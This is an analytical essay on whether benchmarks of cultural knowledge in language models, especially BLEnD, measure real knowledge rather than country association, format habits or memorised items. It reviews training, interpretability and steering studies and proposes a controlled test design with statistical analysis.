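Memorised answers can't explain the larger gain, because the training and test questions come from different templates. Learning where jelly is a common preschool snack doesn't help a model identify where running is the most popular summer sport. But the same 16 regions appear in both training and test, and in the picture format they are also the answer options. A model could improve its score by learning to stop choosing the United States whenever it is unsure, or to answer with a single letter, without learning anything about how people live.

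The gap between 16 and 4 points may come from what the pictures show. If training on pictures mostly teaches a model to recognise a region from shop signs and tablecloths, that skill won't help with text-only questions. Training on text can't teach a model to read backgrounds, so the 16-point rise in picture scores must come from something else, perhaps practice in linking things to regions. The researchers call these experiments preliminary, and averages alone can't establish the cause. A useful control would train the same models on questions in the same format about another subject, such as which animals live in which country. If picture scores still rose by about 16 points, the models would mainly have learned the format.

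Holding out countries as well as question templates would reveal more about what a model learns from training. Suppose a model is trained on half of the questions for half of the countries. Any gain on new questions about new countries could only come from learning the format or making better use of what the model already knows. A larger gain on new questions about the training countries would suggest that it had also learned what is associated with those countries. A larger gain on the training questions about new countries would suggest that it had learned what sort of answer each question usually has.

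### Gains and losses without new facts

A score can rise even when the training data adds no knowledge. In *Cross-Lingual Consensus* (2026), Soegeng, Sutanto and Nguyen trained models on data the models had generated themselves. This raised the models' scores on BLEnD's English questions by about 5% on average. Since the data contained only what the models could already produce, the training probably made their knowledge easier to use in English, or made them more consistent when unsure.

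Adding cultural material doesn't always help, either. In *The Culture Funnel*, Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues (2026) used a language model to check 5.6 million pieces of training data for cultural content. It tagged 65% of a sample of web text as cultural, but only 12% of a dataset for teaching models to follow instructions and less than 1% of one for teaching them to reason. They argue that culture is lost in the later stages of training.

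They then tried to restore some of what was missing by further training Tiny Aya Global, a model with 3.35 billion parameters, on the cultural part of an instruction dataset, about 475,000 examples. In a second experiment, they started from an earlier stage of the model and used the whole dataset. They compared ordinary training with training on examples labeled with things like culture, location and task.

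| Test | Change after training on cultural examples | Change from adding labels |
|---|---|---|
| NormAd (manners) | +0.2 | +8.0 |
| BLEnD (everyday knowledge) | −0.8 | −1.0 |
| BBQ (social bias) | 0.0 | +6.0 |
| MGSM (mathematics) | −5.0 | 0.0 |
| GlobalMMLU (general knowledge) | −1.6 | +2.3 |

Sahu and colleagues call the first set of results disappointing. But the results are weak evidence that cultural training can't work, because the examples were probably poor material for learning about everyday life. The dataset consisted mostly of translations of 50,000 English prompts into 66 languages, so the 475,000 cultural examples come from only about 7,000 prompts. The tags were also broad. A request to translate a line about a "Crescent King" into Brazilian Portuguese counts as cultural, although it teaches a model nothing about what Brazilians eat.

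The second experiment is more informative about the tests. The examples were the same with and without labels, so the 8-point rise on NormAd can't have come from additional examples of good manners. The labels may have helped the model connect a story with the country it names, or changed how readily it answered "yes", "no" or "neither". Scores on BLEnD, which depends more on knowing particular facts, did not improve. A rise on NormAd alone is therefore poor evidence that a model has learned new customs.

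### Proverbs, poems and grammar

Facts about daily life may not transfer from one topic to another. In *Figurative and Cultural Knowledge in LLMs*, Attia, Diab and Solorio (2026) tested whether learning to interpret proverbs and poems also helps a model answer questions about the culture they come from. It might, because proverbs and poems draw on a community's shared experience.

Attia and colleagues trained four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, two of them designed for Arabic. They used five sets of 800 to 1,000 Arabic examples, one set at a time. Two sets covered culture, one covered proverbs, one covered poetry, and the fifth, a control, covered Arabic language and grammar. They tested the models on AraDiCE, which has 180 multiple-choice questions about culture in six Arab countries.

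| Training data | Average change on the cultural questions, in points |
|---|---|
| Language and grammar (control) | +2.4 |
| Palm (culture) | +0.3 |
| Poetry | 0.0 |
| Proverbs | −0.2 |
| ArabCulture (culture) | −0.4 |

Training on proverbs or poetry did not help the models answer the cultural questions. Training on poetry did improve their understanding of Egyptian idioms by 2.3 points, the only statistically significant average effect in the study. The models therefore seem to have learned something about figurative language from the poems.

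The cultural sets didn't help either. A thousand examples can cover only a tiny part of life in the Arab world, and a model trained on how families in Cairo celebrate a birth learns little about what people in Amman eat for breakfast. If the training and test questions cover different facts, a model can learn every training example and still score no higher on the test.

Only the control set raised all four models' scores. Attia and colleagues suggest that the test questions may depend more on general Arabic skill than on cultural knowledge. That would seriously weaken the test's construct validity, but the evidence is weak. A rise of 2.4 points on 180 questions is only about four more correct answers, and the average rise was not statistically significant. The control questions also came from Arabic sources, so they may contain some cultural information.

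These experiments were unlikely to teach a multiple-choice shortcut, because Attia and colleagues removed the wrong options from the training data and had the models write the answer. In this respect, their study is a cleaner test of learning about culture than *BLEnD-Vis*, which used multiple choice in both training and testing. To find out whether the models can learn customs from text, researchers could put the facts behind half of AraDiCE's questions into short articles, train on those, and compare scores on the two halves. A gain limited to the half with articles would have to come from the facts, because both halves use the same format.

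## Evidence from inside the models

Training experiments show what changes a score, but not which parts of a model produce it. When a company publishes a model's weights, researchers can look for those parts. A language model passes text through a stack of layers (32 in Llama 3.1 8B), and each layer calculates thousands of values, called neurons, for every piece of the text. Researchers can train a small program to read information from the neurons, such as which country a question is about. They can also set some neurons to zero, or overwrite them with values from another run, and see whether the answer changes.

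Switching off groups of neurons could help separate stored knowledge from a test-taking habit. For example, one group might store the fact that West Javanese children snack on jelly, while another helps the model eliminate odd-looking options. Switching off the first group should then damage both free and multiple-choice answers, while switching off the second should damage only multiple-choice answers.

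Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, warn against two common errors in such work. The first is to assume that a model uses a piece of information in its answer because a program can read that information from the model. The second is to assume that we know what a neuron does because switching it off changes the answer, when this shows only that the neuron matters.

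### Locating a habit on purpose

The clearest demonstration comes from mathematics. In *Establishing Trustworthy LLM Evaluation via Shortcut Neuron Analysis*, Zhu, Tu and colleagues (2025) trained copies of LLaMA2 7B on half of the test questions in GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. They compared these with clean copies and found about 5,000 neurons that seemed to give the trained copies their unfair advantage. They then replaced the values of those neurons with the values from the original model.

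After the procedure, the score of a copy that had seen the test questions five times fell from 80.0% to 30.2%, while that of a clean copy trained on general instructions rose from 20.2% to 21.5%. A copy trained on GSM8K's official practice questions also lost 6.5 points. Zhu and colleagues attribute those points to familiarity with the format, though some may have reflected real skill.

The same procedure could help detect memorised BLEnD items. It would be much harder to use on country association, because it requires a copy of the model without these associations, and every model learns them from ordinary text.

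### The neurons behind BLEnD scores

Yamamoto, Kumon and colleagues (2025), in *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models*, searched six open models for neurons that support cultural answers. Their method, CULNIG, gives each neuron n a score for each item:

score = n × ∂P/∂n ≈ P(neuron as it is) − P(neuron set to zero)

P is the probability of the right answer, and ∂P/∂n is how quickly P changes with the neuron's value. The score estimates how much P would fall without the neuron, so the researchers don't have to switch off hundreds of thousands of neurons one by one.

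They scored the neurons on 12,701 BLEnD items about food, work and sport. Neurons that help with reading options or answering in the right format would also score well, so they subtracted each neuron's score on a control set. The control items keep the four options and the instructions but omit the question, including the country's name. A second filter removed neurons that respond to country names. It used short passages that need no cultural knowledge, such as one in which Matthew applies for internships in two countries, hears back from one, and goes there.

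The selected neurons made up less than 1% of each model's total. The table shows accuracy before and after Yamamoto and colleagues switched them off. The BLEnD items cover education, family and holidays, topics that played no part in selecting the neurons. CommonsenseQA tests general common sense, and QNLI asks whether a sentence answers a question.

| Model | BLEnD | CulturalBench | NormAd | CommonsenseQA | QNLI |
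|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 64.2 → 37.9 | 78.1 → 62.0 | 58.5 → 52.0 | 79.7 → 75.1 | 75.4 → 72.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 61.4 → 40.0 | 81.3 → 69.8 | 58.8 → 52.3 | 80.9 → 79.3 | 91.4 → 90.8 |
| Qwen3 14B | 66.0 → 35.8 | 76.9 → 57.1 | 56.9 → 49.0 | 81.8 → 75.2 | 71.3 → 76.2 |
| Phi-4 | 63.9 → 35.1 | 78.3 → 57.7 | 59.7 → 51.8 | 80.4 → 70.6 | 89.2 → 85.8 |
| Falcon3 10B | 58.0 → 35.5 | 71.7 → 56.8 | 55.3 → 48.8 | 79.7 → 71.9 | 74.6 → 70.3 |
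| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.2 → 32.2 | 70.5 → 36.9 | 47.7 → 37.7 | 76.7 → 52.0 | 64.4 → 48.6 |
| Random guessing | 25 | 25 | 33.3 | 20 | 50 |

Switching off the same number of random neurons lowered BLEnD scores by at most about 2.4 points. The effect of switching off the identified neurons also carried over to new topics and to other teams' benchmarks, so these neurons can't just hold answers to the items used to find them. Four of the six models got worse at predicting a country's answers to a values survey.

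Llama is a poor example because it also lost 25 points on CommonsenseQA and fell to chance on QNLI, so much of its cultural decline may be general damage. Hu and colleagues describe a similar problem in neuroscience. Suddenly silencing one brain region in zebra finches stops their song, but birds with permanent damage to that region recover their song. The sudden loss evidently disrupts other regions too.

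The results also depend heavily on how the neurons are selected. Each neuron gets a separate score at every word, and the researchers normally kept the highest. When they used the average instead, they selected a similar number of neurons in Gemma 3 12B, but switching those off lowered the model's BLEnD score by only five points.

### Free answers suffer less

Yamamoto and colleagues conclude that the neurons encode cultural concepts, including knowledge and values. Their short-answer results give some reason to doubt this. Gemma 3 12B lost two thirds of its advantage over guessing on multiple choice, but its score on BLEnD's short-answer questions about the same three topics fell from 51.1% to 42.8%, a loss of about a sixth. The models other than Llama lost 59% to 74% of their multiple-choice advantage but only 16% to 25% of their short-answer scores.

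If the neurons mainly stored facts, scores on free answers should fall about as much as scores on multiple-choice questions. The smaller drop on free answers is consistent with neurons that help the model choose among options, for instance by linking an option to the country. But the short questions were in local languages and accepted several answers, which may have made the drop smaller. Repeating them in English would remove the language difference.

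The two controls don't rule out country association either. A neuron that links seblak with West Java contributes little when the country's name is missing, so it gets a low score on the options-only items and the subtraction doesn't remove it. The second filter also leaves it in, because working out where Matthew did his internship doesn't require knowing about seblak.

Yamamoto and colleagues also looked for neurons tied to individual countries. Switching off the neurons for Mexico damaged answers about Mexico most and answers about Spain second most. Shared customs would produce this pattern, but so would shared associations. The strongest neuron for Iran helped with only 38% of the items about Iran, which is fair evidence that it isn't a general switch for "Iran", but it could still encode associations between Iran and particular things.

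### When a false statement overrides the answer

*The Culture Within* (Arif, Danisman and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a wrong answer means that the model lacks the knowledge. Its benchmark, CultureLens (October 2026), has 9,261 scenarios about 75 countries, based on the Cultural Atlas. In one, a guest in Indonesia hands the host a wrapped birthday present. The documented norm is to open it later, and the false norm is to open it immediately. The models gave advice in their own words, and two other models judged whether the advice matched the documented norm.

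| Information in the prompt | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen3.5 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario only | 43.7% | 40.4% | 51.9% |
| Country | 58.2% | 63.2% | 74.5% |
| Country and true norm | 92.6% | 93.1% | 95.5% |
| Country and false norm | 17.6% | 16.2% | 42.9% |

Giving the models the false norm along with the country lowered accuracy by 32 to 47 points. Even on scenarios they had answered correctly from the country alone, the models stayed correct only 26%, 24% and 52% of the time.

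The researchers then took 400 scenarios and blocked the attention mechanism in Llama and Gemma, which carries information from earlier words to later ones, so that the answer could not draw on the words of the false norm.

| Correct answers despite the false norm | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Right from the country alone, no blocking | 25.5% | 17.6% |
| Right from the country alone, blocked in a few middle layers | 66.0% | 73.2% |
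| Right from the country alone, blocked in all layers | 88.9% | 85.7% |
| Wrong from the country alone, no blocking | 7.3% | 7.0% |
| Wrong from the country alone, blocked in all layers | 13.9% | 25.8% |

Blocking adds no facts about Indonesia, so if the right answer returns, the model must already have been able to produce it, and the false norm had overridden it. When the model had answered wrongly given only the country, there was much less to restore.

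However, part of this result was almost guaranteed. Blocking a sentence in every layer has nearly the same effect as deleting it from the prompt, and the model gets the scenarios in the upper rows right without that sentence. Blocking it only in the middle layers is more informative. Blocking it in four of Llama's 32 layers produced 73% of the full effect, and blocking it in six of Gemma's 48 produced 86%. The false norm therefore affects the answer mainly through the middle layers, and the model can still give its original answer when the norm is blocked there.

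"Knowledge" may also be too strong a word for what the false norm overrides. The models gave the right advice in 40% to 52% of cases without being given the country, so some of the restored answers probably reflect only general good manners. A stricter test would use only scenarios that a model gets wrong without the country and right with it.

Following the false norm is not always a failure, either. In 12 of 15 sampled cases, Qwen attributed the norm to the prompt, as if the user had set a rule for the scenario. Qwen's correct answers fell from 48% to 5% when the prompt credited the norm to a guide to local customs, and rose to 91% when the user expressed doubt about the norm.

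These results also confirm the worry that a model may follow a supplied norm even when it is false. Llama and Gemma adopted true norms that contradicted their own answers about 85% of the time, but they also adopted false norms 74% and 77% of the time, respectively.

Arif and colleagues found that training affects deference and knowledge differently. Training on questions that named only the country improved ordinary answers but made models more likely to accept false norms. Adding examples that corrected false norms raised resistance to between 85% and 92%, with similar results for countries left out of training. But no model got more than 79% right when given only the country.

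### Reading the country layer by layer

In *CulTrace*, Yu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tried to follow an answer as it forms. They trained a second language model to turn the values in each layer into a sentence, and applied it to three open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. For a question about snacks at South Korean shopping malls, the sentences from the first few layers were irrelevant. Those from layers 10 to 14 were about snacks in Japan, the one from layer 18 mentioned Korean fried chicken, and the one from layer 22 mentioned hotteok, a filled pancake, which was the model's final answer.

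The topic usually appeared first, then the country, then the answer. In Llama 3.1 8B, the right country first appeared around layer 13 for China and the United States, layer 18 for Azerbaijan and layer 22 for Algeria. In earlier layers, the sentences often named a wider region or a default country (Japan for Llama, the United States for Gemma). Yu and colleagues suggest targeting these middle layers to improve cultural answers.

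The traces are suggestive, but they don't show whether the first model uses the information that the second model decodes. Some of the Japanese snacks may come from the second model's own tendencies. Yu and colleagues did check that the decoded reasons resembled the first model's later explanations more closely than reasons decoded from science questions did. They could test whether the intermediate country affects the answer by replacing "Japan" with "Greece" inside the first model at layer 12.

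Even an accurate trace of a model's computation would be consistent with the model answering by country association. The model could classify a question as being about snacks, identify the country as Korea, and output a famous Korean snack without having learned what people there eat at shopping malls.

### Steering without naming the country

Changing a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a prompt, can also bring out local answers. In *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, Veselovsky and colleagues compared Gemma 2 9B's activations on prompts with and without a line such as "I live in Turkey". The average difference is a steering vector, which they could add while the model answered a prompt that named no country. Each question had two options, one local and one American.

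| Questions | No country named | Steered with a vector from the name questions | Country named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common names | 60.7% | 74.8% | 90.9% |
| Cities | 42.6% | 66.7% | 100.0% |
| CulturalBench | 75.2% | 76.9% | 86.0% |

The vector in the middle column came only from questions about people's names, so it can hardly contain facts about cities. It must have helped Gemma use something it had already learned. What Gemma had learned may be association, though, since the gain was large for names and cities but less than two points on CulturalBench.

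The researchers point out that the vector might just steer the model towards any answer that isn't American. An average of vectors from other countries raised the share of local answers for Russia from 55.1% to 69.1%, almost as much as Russia's own vector did. They found a similar improvement when every option came from a different culture, which makes a bias against American answers less likely.

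Khanuja, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation*, used features inside Gemma 2 9B to steer its open-ended writing toward a country's culture. Two AI judges compared the steered texts with texts from prompts that named the country. They judged the steered texts more faithful to the culture in 48% of comparisons and less faithful in 24%, and found rarer cultural details in them. This suggests that naming a country doesn't bring out everything a model has learned about it. But the researchers chose the features by how much they revealed about the country, and one feature shared by Mediterranean countries is about olives. The features are therefore country associations by design, even if the details they bring out are accurate.

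### Separating associations from facts about practices

*Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (Saynova, Hagström and colleagues, 2024) offers a template for the missing control. A language model may complete "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden" because it has memorised her birthplace or because her name sounds Swedish. Saynova and colleagues sorted such answers before looking inside three models. To isolate the effect of names, they used invented people, whose birthplaces no model could have memorised. Recalled facts depended mainly on middle layers, while guesses and answers based on surface cues depended more on late ones. Of 1,209 correct answers that earlier researchers had treated as recalled facts, 510 probably relied on surface cues.

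The simplest improvement to CULNIG would be a third control set that keeps the country and the options but leaves out the question. A neuron that links jelly or cilok with West Java would score high on this set, so subtracting that score would remove much of what country association contributes.

Researchers could then switch off the remaining neurons and compare the effect on two kinds of question. In the first, the model picks which of four foods comes from West Java. In the second, it picks what preschool children there eat from a list of only West Javanese foods, and local people confirm which answers are wrong.

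| Neurons mainly carry | Matching foods to the region | Choosing among local foods |
|---|---|---|
| Country association | Large fall | Little change |
| Facts about practices | Little change | Large fall |
| Both, or general abilities | Large fall | Large fall |

A general common-sense test would help interpret the last row. The original CULNIG neurons should go through the same comparison, because the new subtraction might also discard neurons that carry both associations and facts.

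Even with this control, the results would apply only to the models tested. These cultural studies examined the internals of models with at most 27 billion parameters, all well behind the strongest models of late 2026. Size may matter, since switching off the selected neurons lowered Gemma 3 27B's CulturalBench score by a smaller proportion than the 12B version's. Outside researchers can't run these experiments on Claude, GPT or Gemini because the companies that make them don't publish the weights, but those companies could.

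## A combined test that separates the explanations

Researchers can separate most of the explanations for a right answer without looking inside the model, by changing one part of a test item at a time and giving credit only when the model gets the same fact right each time. They can start from BLEnD's existing data.

### Two controls on one fact

For example, an item could test the fact that jelly is a common snack for preschool children in West Java. The first control changes only the country, so a different one of the same four options becomes correct. The second changes only the question, and all four options are West Javanese foods for different occasions.

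| Country changes (preschool snack) | Right answer | Question changes (West Java) | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| West Java | jelly | Preschool snack | jelly |
| Greece | toast | Popular street food | cilok |
| North Korea | candy | Traditional food at Eid | ketupat (rice cakes) |
| Assam | mashed potato rice | Common breakfast | chicken porridge |

Ketupat and chicken porridge are plausible examples that local people would have to confirm. The other foods come from BLEnD.

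Each option is correct exactly once in its set, so a model that always prefers jelly or always answers D scores 25% as long as the options stay in the same order.

A model that relies on country association can still pass the first control. If it links toast with Greece, it will switch to toast when the country changes to Greece. *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (2026), a study of simulated survey answers, makes the same point about attitudes. Changing the country in a prompt may move a model's answers towards what people there think or towards what others say about them, and the shift looks the same either way.

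The second control makes this shortcut ineffective, because a model that picks the food it links most strongly with West Java gives the same answer to all four questions, perhaps cilok, and is right only once. But general knowledge of which foods suit which occasions can still help. Someone who has never heard of West Java may choose porridge for breakfast and jelly for small children.

The earlier sum, a + b + d + k, shows why the controls complement each other. Changing only the country does not change an option's general appeal (a) or its fit with the question (b), but a model can still pass by using the option's association with the country (d). Changing only the question does not change a or d, but a model can still pass by using b. A model that passes both controls on the same facts must be using both the country and the question.

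### Published tests of either control

Acquaye and colleagues came closest to running both, with their questions about Ghana and the United States. In one run, the only options were the Ghanaian and American answers, such as a susu box and a piggy bank. Llama 3 70B, a 2024 model, chose the Ghanaian answer for 67% of the questions set in Ghana and the American answer for 82% of those set in the United States. If the model had given the same answer to both versions of every question, the two figures would add up to 100%. They add up to 149%, so it must have answered both versions correctly for at least 49% of the questions. However, the versions differed in more than the country's name, including details such as coins (pesewas or pennies) and pronouns.

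In the run with one right and one wrong answer from the same country, Llama scored 95.6% on the American questions. That run is easier than the second control because, for example, it never paired the susu box with another container in which Ghanaians might keep coins.

The best evidence on same-country distractors comes from *Seeing Culture* (Satar, Ma and colleagues, 2025), which tests models with picture questions about music, games, dances, celebrations and weddings in seven Southeast Asian countries. The model chooses among four pictures from the same category. In one question, it must find the object that symbolises the elders' blessing at a Thai wedding. The wrong pictures come from other countries, from the same country, or from a mixture of the two, while the question and the right picture stay the same.

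| Model | Other countries | Mixture | Same country |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 91.1% | 88.2% | 73.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 90.2% | 85.4% | 71.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90.2% | 85.0% | 68.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 61.5% | 54.9% | 44.2% |
| InternVL2.5-4B | 30.3% | 32.2% | 30.8% |

The top three models lost 17 to 22 points when the wrong pictures came from the same country as the correct one. GPT-4.1's same-country score, corrected for guessing, suggests that it knew about 58% of the answers. It would then have had to choose correctly on about 77% of the questions it did not know to reach 90% with foreign pictures. Satar and colleagues suggest that country clues in the questions help models eliminate foreign pictures.

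That estimate is rough because the two sets of questions overlap but are not identical (834 and 840 out of 1,093). Also, two objects from one country may look alike or both fit the question, which would lower people's scores too. The top models still scored far above 25% with same-country pictures, so eliminating foreign options can't explain all of their success. InternVL showed no difference, but it was barely above chance throughout, so its score could not have dropped much.

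This experiment changed the wrong options but kept the question the same, so a model did not have to change its answer to suit the occasion. As of December 2026, no one seems to have run both controls on everyday knowledge across many countries.

### A block that simple addition can't solve

A model can still pass both controls by adding b and d. To rule this out, a researcher needs two countries where the answers to two questions are swapped.

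A well-known example involves Christmas and New Year. In the UK, Christmas is mainly for family, and people more often see in the New Year with friends. In Japan, New Year is the family holiday, and Christmas Eve is an evening for couples. (BLEnD's votes support the British family answer. The other three would need a similar check.)

| | UK | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Holiday mainly spent with family | Christmas | New Year |
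| Holiday more often spent with friends or a partner | New Year | Christmas |

Let D be the model's preference for Christmas over New Year. If the model only adds associations, then

D(question, country) = A + B(question) + C(country)

where A is its general preference for Christmas, B is the part that depends on the question, and C is the part that depends on the country. It follows that

D(family, UK) + D(friends, Japan) = D(family, Japan) + D(friends, UK)

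because both sides equal 2A plus the same two Bs and two Cs. But all four answers are right only if both terms on the left are positive and both on the right are negative. No such sum can do this, so a model that only adds gets at most three of the four right. To get all four, it must treat this holiday, on this occasion, in this country as a combination.

Swaps this clean are rare, and a test made only of them would cover an unrepresentative set of customs. A sensible design would use the two controls for most of the test and include a few dozen swapped blocks as a check.

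### Three smaller additions

The first part of the test is free recall of the same facts, where any answer that local people gave counts as correct. Free recall lowers everyone's score, so the results need to be compared with local people's scores.

New templates control for memorization. After the model's training cutoff, local people write new questions, such as what parents pack for a child's first day at nursery, and other local people answer them. Nobody should publish the questions or answers before the test. The new questions may be harder than the old ones. A model that finished training before Myung and colleagues released BLEnD in 2024 can help measure this, because it can't have trained on either the old or the new questions. If it scores five points lower on the new templates than on the old ones, and a recent model scores 30 points lower, memorization is a likely cause of the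 difference.

Asking the question without naming a country shows the model's default answer. For subjective questions, Miao and colleagues filled the same conversation with either cues to a country or neutral phrases, and checked whether the answer changed. If a model answers "toast" to the snack question when no country is named, the same correct answer for Greece is weak evidence that it knows anything about Greece.

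Researchers also need to know whether the model understands the options. *ValueGround* (2026), which uses pairs of pictures to test values in different countries, includes a run in which no country is named and the model only has to match each picture to its meaning. The equivalent here is to ask the model what cilok is. A model that doesn't recognise the word may still know that people in West Java buy balls of tapioca in the street.

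### What each route predicts

The table applies these tests to the five routes to a right answer. Each row assumes that the model uses only that route.

| Route | Country changes | Question changes | Free recall | New templates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | High | High | Fairly high | High on both controls |
| Country association | High | About 25% | Low, with many famous dishes | High when the country changes, about 25% when the question changes |
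| Cues in the option set | 25% | 25% | No help | 25% |
| Elimination | Above 25% if the model knows the other countries | Above 25% if it knows the other occasions | No help | As with the old templates |
| Remembered items | High | High | High | About 25% |

A model that has memorised an item will still pass both controls, because the question, the country and "jelly" still go together when the other options change, but a model that has memorised only the answer's letter will fail. Models can also still use elimination. A model that knows the snacks in Greece, North Korea and Assam can work out the fourth. In the second control, though, elimination requires knowledge of three other West Javanese occasions, which is much closer to what the test should measure.

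The following results are invented. They show three models that look almost equally good on ordinary BLEnD items.

| Invented scores | Ordinary items | Country changes | Question changes | Both right | Free recall | New templates, both right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local people | 93% | 94% | 90% | 86% | 78% | 85% |
| Model A | 90% | 86% | 80% | 72% | 66% | 70% |
| Model B | 88% | 85% | 34% | 30% | 28% | 29% |
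| Model C | 95% | 93% | 90% | 86% | 85% | 35% |

Model A has learned most of the answers. It scores somewhat lower than local people on every part of the test, but its scores drop on the same parts as theirs.

Model B mostly relies on country association. Its score falls sharply to 34% when the wrong options are local, which implies, after correcting for guessing, that it knows only about 12% of the answers. Its free-recall score is higher than 12%, perhaps because the famous dish is sometimes an accepted answer. Seblak should appear often in its free answers.

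Model C has probably memorised the published data. Its joint score drops by 51 points on new templates, while local people's drops by one. It also does better than local people at free recall, which is suspicious because residents don't all give the same answers.

More than one explanation would apply to a real model. It could use knowledge of Greek customs, rely on association for West Java and have memorized a few hundred BLEnD answers, so researchers should also report these scores by country.

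### Scoring by fact

The "both right" column gives credit only when the model chooses jelly in both sets. Blind guessing would score 6.25% (0.25 × 0.25). A model that relied only on perfect country association would score 25%, because it would always pass the first control and would pass the second by chance a quarter of the time. Model B's 30% is almost five times the guessing rate but only slightly above the score from country association alone.

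Joint scoring lowers the score even of someone who knows the answers, as it does on CulturalBench's Hard version, so the comparison between the two controls is more useful than the drop in score that joint scoring causes.

Suppose Model A's scores come from 400 facts. Both controls cover the same facts, so the appropriate comparison is McNemar's test, which uses only the facts where the two results differ.

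| | Right when the question changes | Wrong when the question changes |
|---|---|---|
| Right when the country changes | 288 | 56 |
| Wrong when the country changes | 32 | 24 |

If the two controls were equally hard for the model, the 88 facts with different results should split about evenly. The test statistic is

χ² = (56 − 32)² / (56 + 32) = 6.5

which is above 3.84, the usual threshold for significance at the 5% level. Model A therefore does better when the country changes. But its gap is six points and the gap for local people is four, so very little of it needs an explanation in terms of country association. A significant result here may only mean that the local options are harder for everyone.

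### Why thousands of items can be worth a few hundred

McNemar's test assumes independent facts, and these aren't. Some questions are easy for every country and others are confusing for every country, so results for the same template tend to go together. Statisticians describe the loss of information with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of items per template and ρ is the correlation between results on the same template. Dividing the number of items by the design effect gives the number of independent items that would be equally informative.

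For example, suppose a model scores 80% on BLEnD's 37,557 multiple-choice items, all 500 templates remain in use, and ρ is 0.2. (This value of ρ is invented; a researcher would estimate it from the results.) If the items were independent, the 95% margin of error would be ±0.4 percentage points. The second row of the table uses the 5,081 items left in *CORAL* after random selection of one version per question and country.

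| Items used | Items per template | Design effect | Equivalent independent items | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 37,557 | 75 | 15.8 | about 2,370 | ±1.6 points |
| 5,081, one version each | 10 | 2.8 | about 1,790 | ±1.9 points |

The true margin of error for the full set is four times the naive one, so two models a point apart may not differ at all. Dropping 86% of the items loses only a quarter of the information. Adding more versions of the same templates would hardly help, because the equivalent number of independent items cannot exceed 2,500, the number of templates divided by ρ. New templates would help far more than new combinations of old options.

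The formula also slightly understates the uncertainty for BLEnD, because it assumes every template has the same number of items. A safer method is to resample whole templates at random many times, recalculate the score each time, and see how much it varies.

For Model A, suppose the 400 facts come from 100 templates with four countries each. With the same ρ for the differences between the two controls, the design effect is 1.6 and the test statistic falls from 6.5 to about 4.1, which is still barely significant.

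By the same reasoning, if results differ on about 22% of the facts, as they do for Model A, roughly 170 independent facts give an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point gap between the controls. The design effect raises this to about 270. A test of 400 facts is therefore enough for one overall conclusion about a model, but far too small to show whether the model relies on association more for West Java than for Greece, which would take at least 170 facts for each place.

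### Options that are also true

If this test fails, the most likely reason is that an option marked wrong is actually right. The first control uses four countries with three wrong options each, so 12 country-option pairs must all be wrong. BLEnD's filter checks only the three pairs for the target country.

A distractor is also unsuitable if it belongs to a category that is itself an accepted answer. *The GaoYao Benchmark* (2026), which builds items in the same way as BLEnD, gives the example of a question about drinks in Malaysian nightclubs with "beer" as the key. "Pepsi" is a bad distractor because it is a carbonated drink, and "carbonated drinks" was another accepted answer.

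*ScopeBench* (2026) handles shared customs by offering "universal norm" and "none of the above" as answers alongside its four countries. It also includes separate questions about each country. That works well for a norm such as thanking a host, but less well for candy, which is common in many places without being the most typical snack in any of them.

A simpler remedy is to ask which of the four foods is *most* common and have local people answer the finished item. The researcher then keeps only the items on which they agree, but this excludes customs on which people legitimately differ.

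### Distractors that a model writes

The two controls need no invented distractors, since every wrong option is the right answer to another item in its set. The model being tested therefore can't identify the right answer from a difference in style between right and wrong options. This advantage is lost if a researcher can't find four facts and has a model invent the missing option, because that option isn't the right answer to any item in the test.

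Models can produce same-country options, but these may also mislead people. *CultureVLM* (2025) asks a model to write them, and its sample item about the erhu, a Chinese fiddle, has three other Chinese instruments as distractors. In *MemeBridge* (2026), 84 Chinese participants chose among three explanations of memes in a cross-cultural test. They picked the correct explanation 58.8% of the time, a wrong one written by a model 24.0% of the time, and a wrong one based on what people had assumed would be misunderstood 17.1% of the time. A model that scored 60% on these items would do about as well as the participants, but its score would look poor without their result for comparison.

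### Who decides, and what it costs

A human baseline has to come from people who did not help set the answer key, and they should see exactly what the model sees. A key set by five annotators is uncertain, because even if only half of a population would give a particular answer, at least four of five randomly chosen people will give it 19% of the time.

Countries may also be the wrong unit. *Common to Whom?* (2026) asked people in five regions of India 611 questions and accepted an answer for a region only if at least four of five participants there agreed. Of the 3,055 combinations of question and region, 1,630 (53%) met that threshold. A single answer key for India would have hidden both the differences between regions and the disagreement within them.

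A small test is affordable. Each fact appears in two sets of four options, so five people judging every option make 40 judgements per fact. At 15 seconds per judgement, each fact takes ten minutes, and 400 facts take about 67 hours. A test with 170 facts for each of BLEnD's 16 places would take about 450 hours, plus the time to write questions and collect a human baseline. For most research groups, finding suitable people will be harder than paying them. Liang and colleagues employed 40 annotators to cover 22 Arab countries and had only two or three for each.

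Even a well-funded version would cover only part of everyday life. The first control requires customs that differ between all four countries, which rules out a question about the most popular sport if the answer is football in all of them. The second requires four occasions with different answers in the same place. Many ordinary habits meet neither condition, so how well a model knows them would not affect its score.
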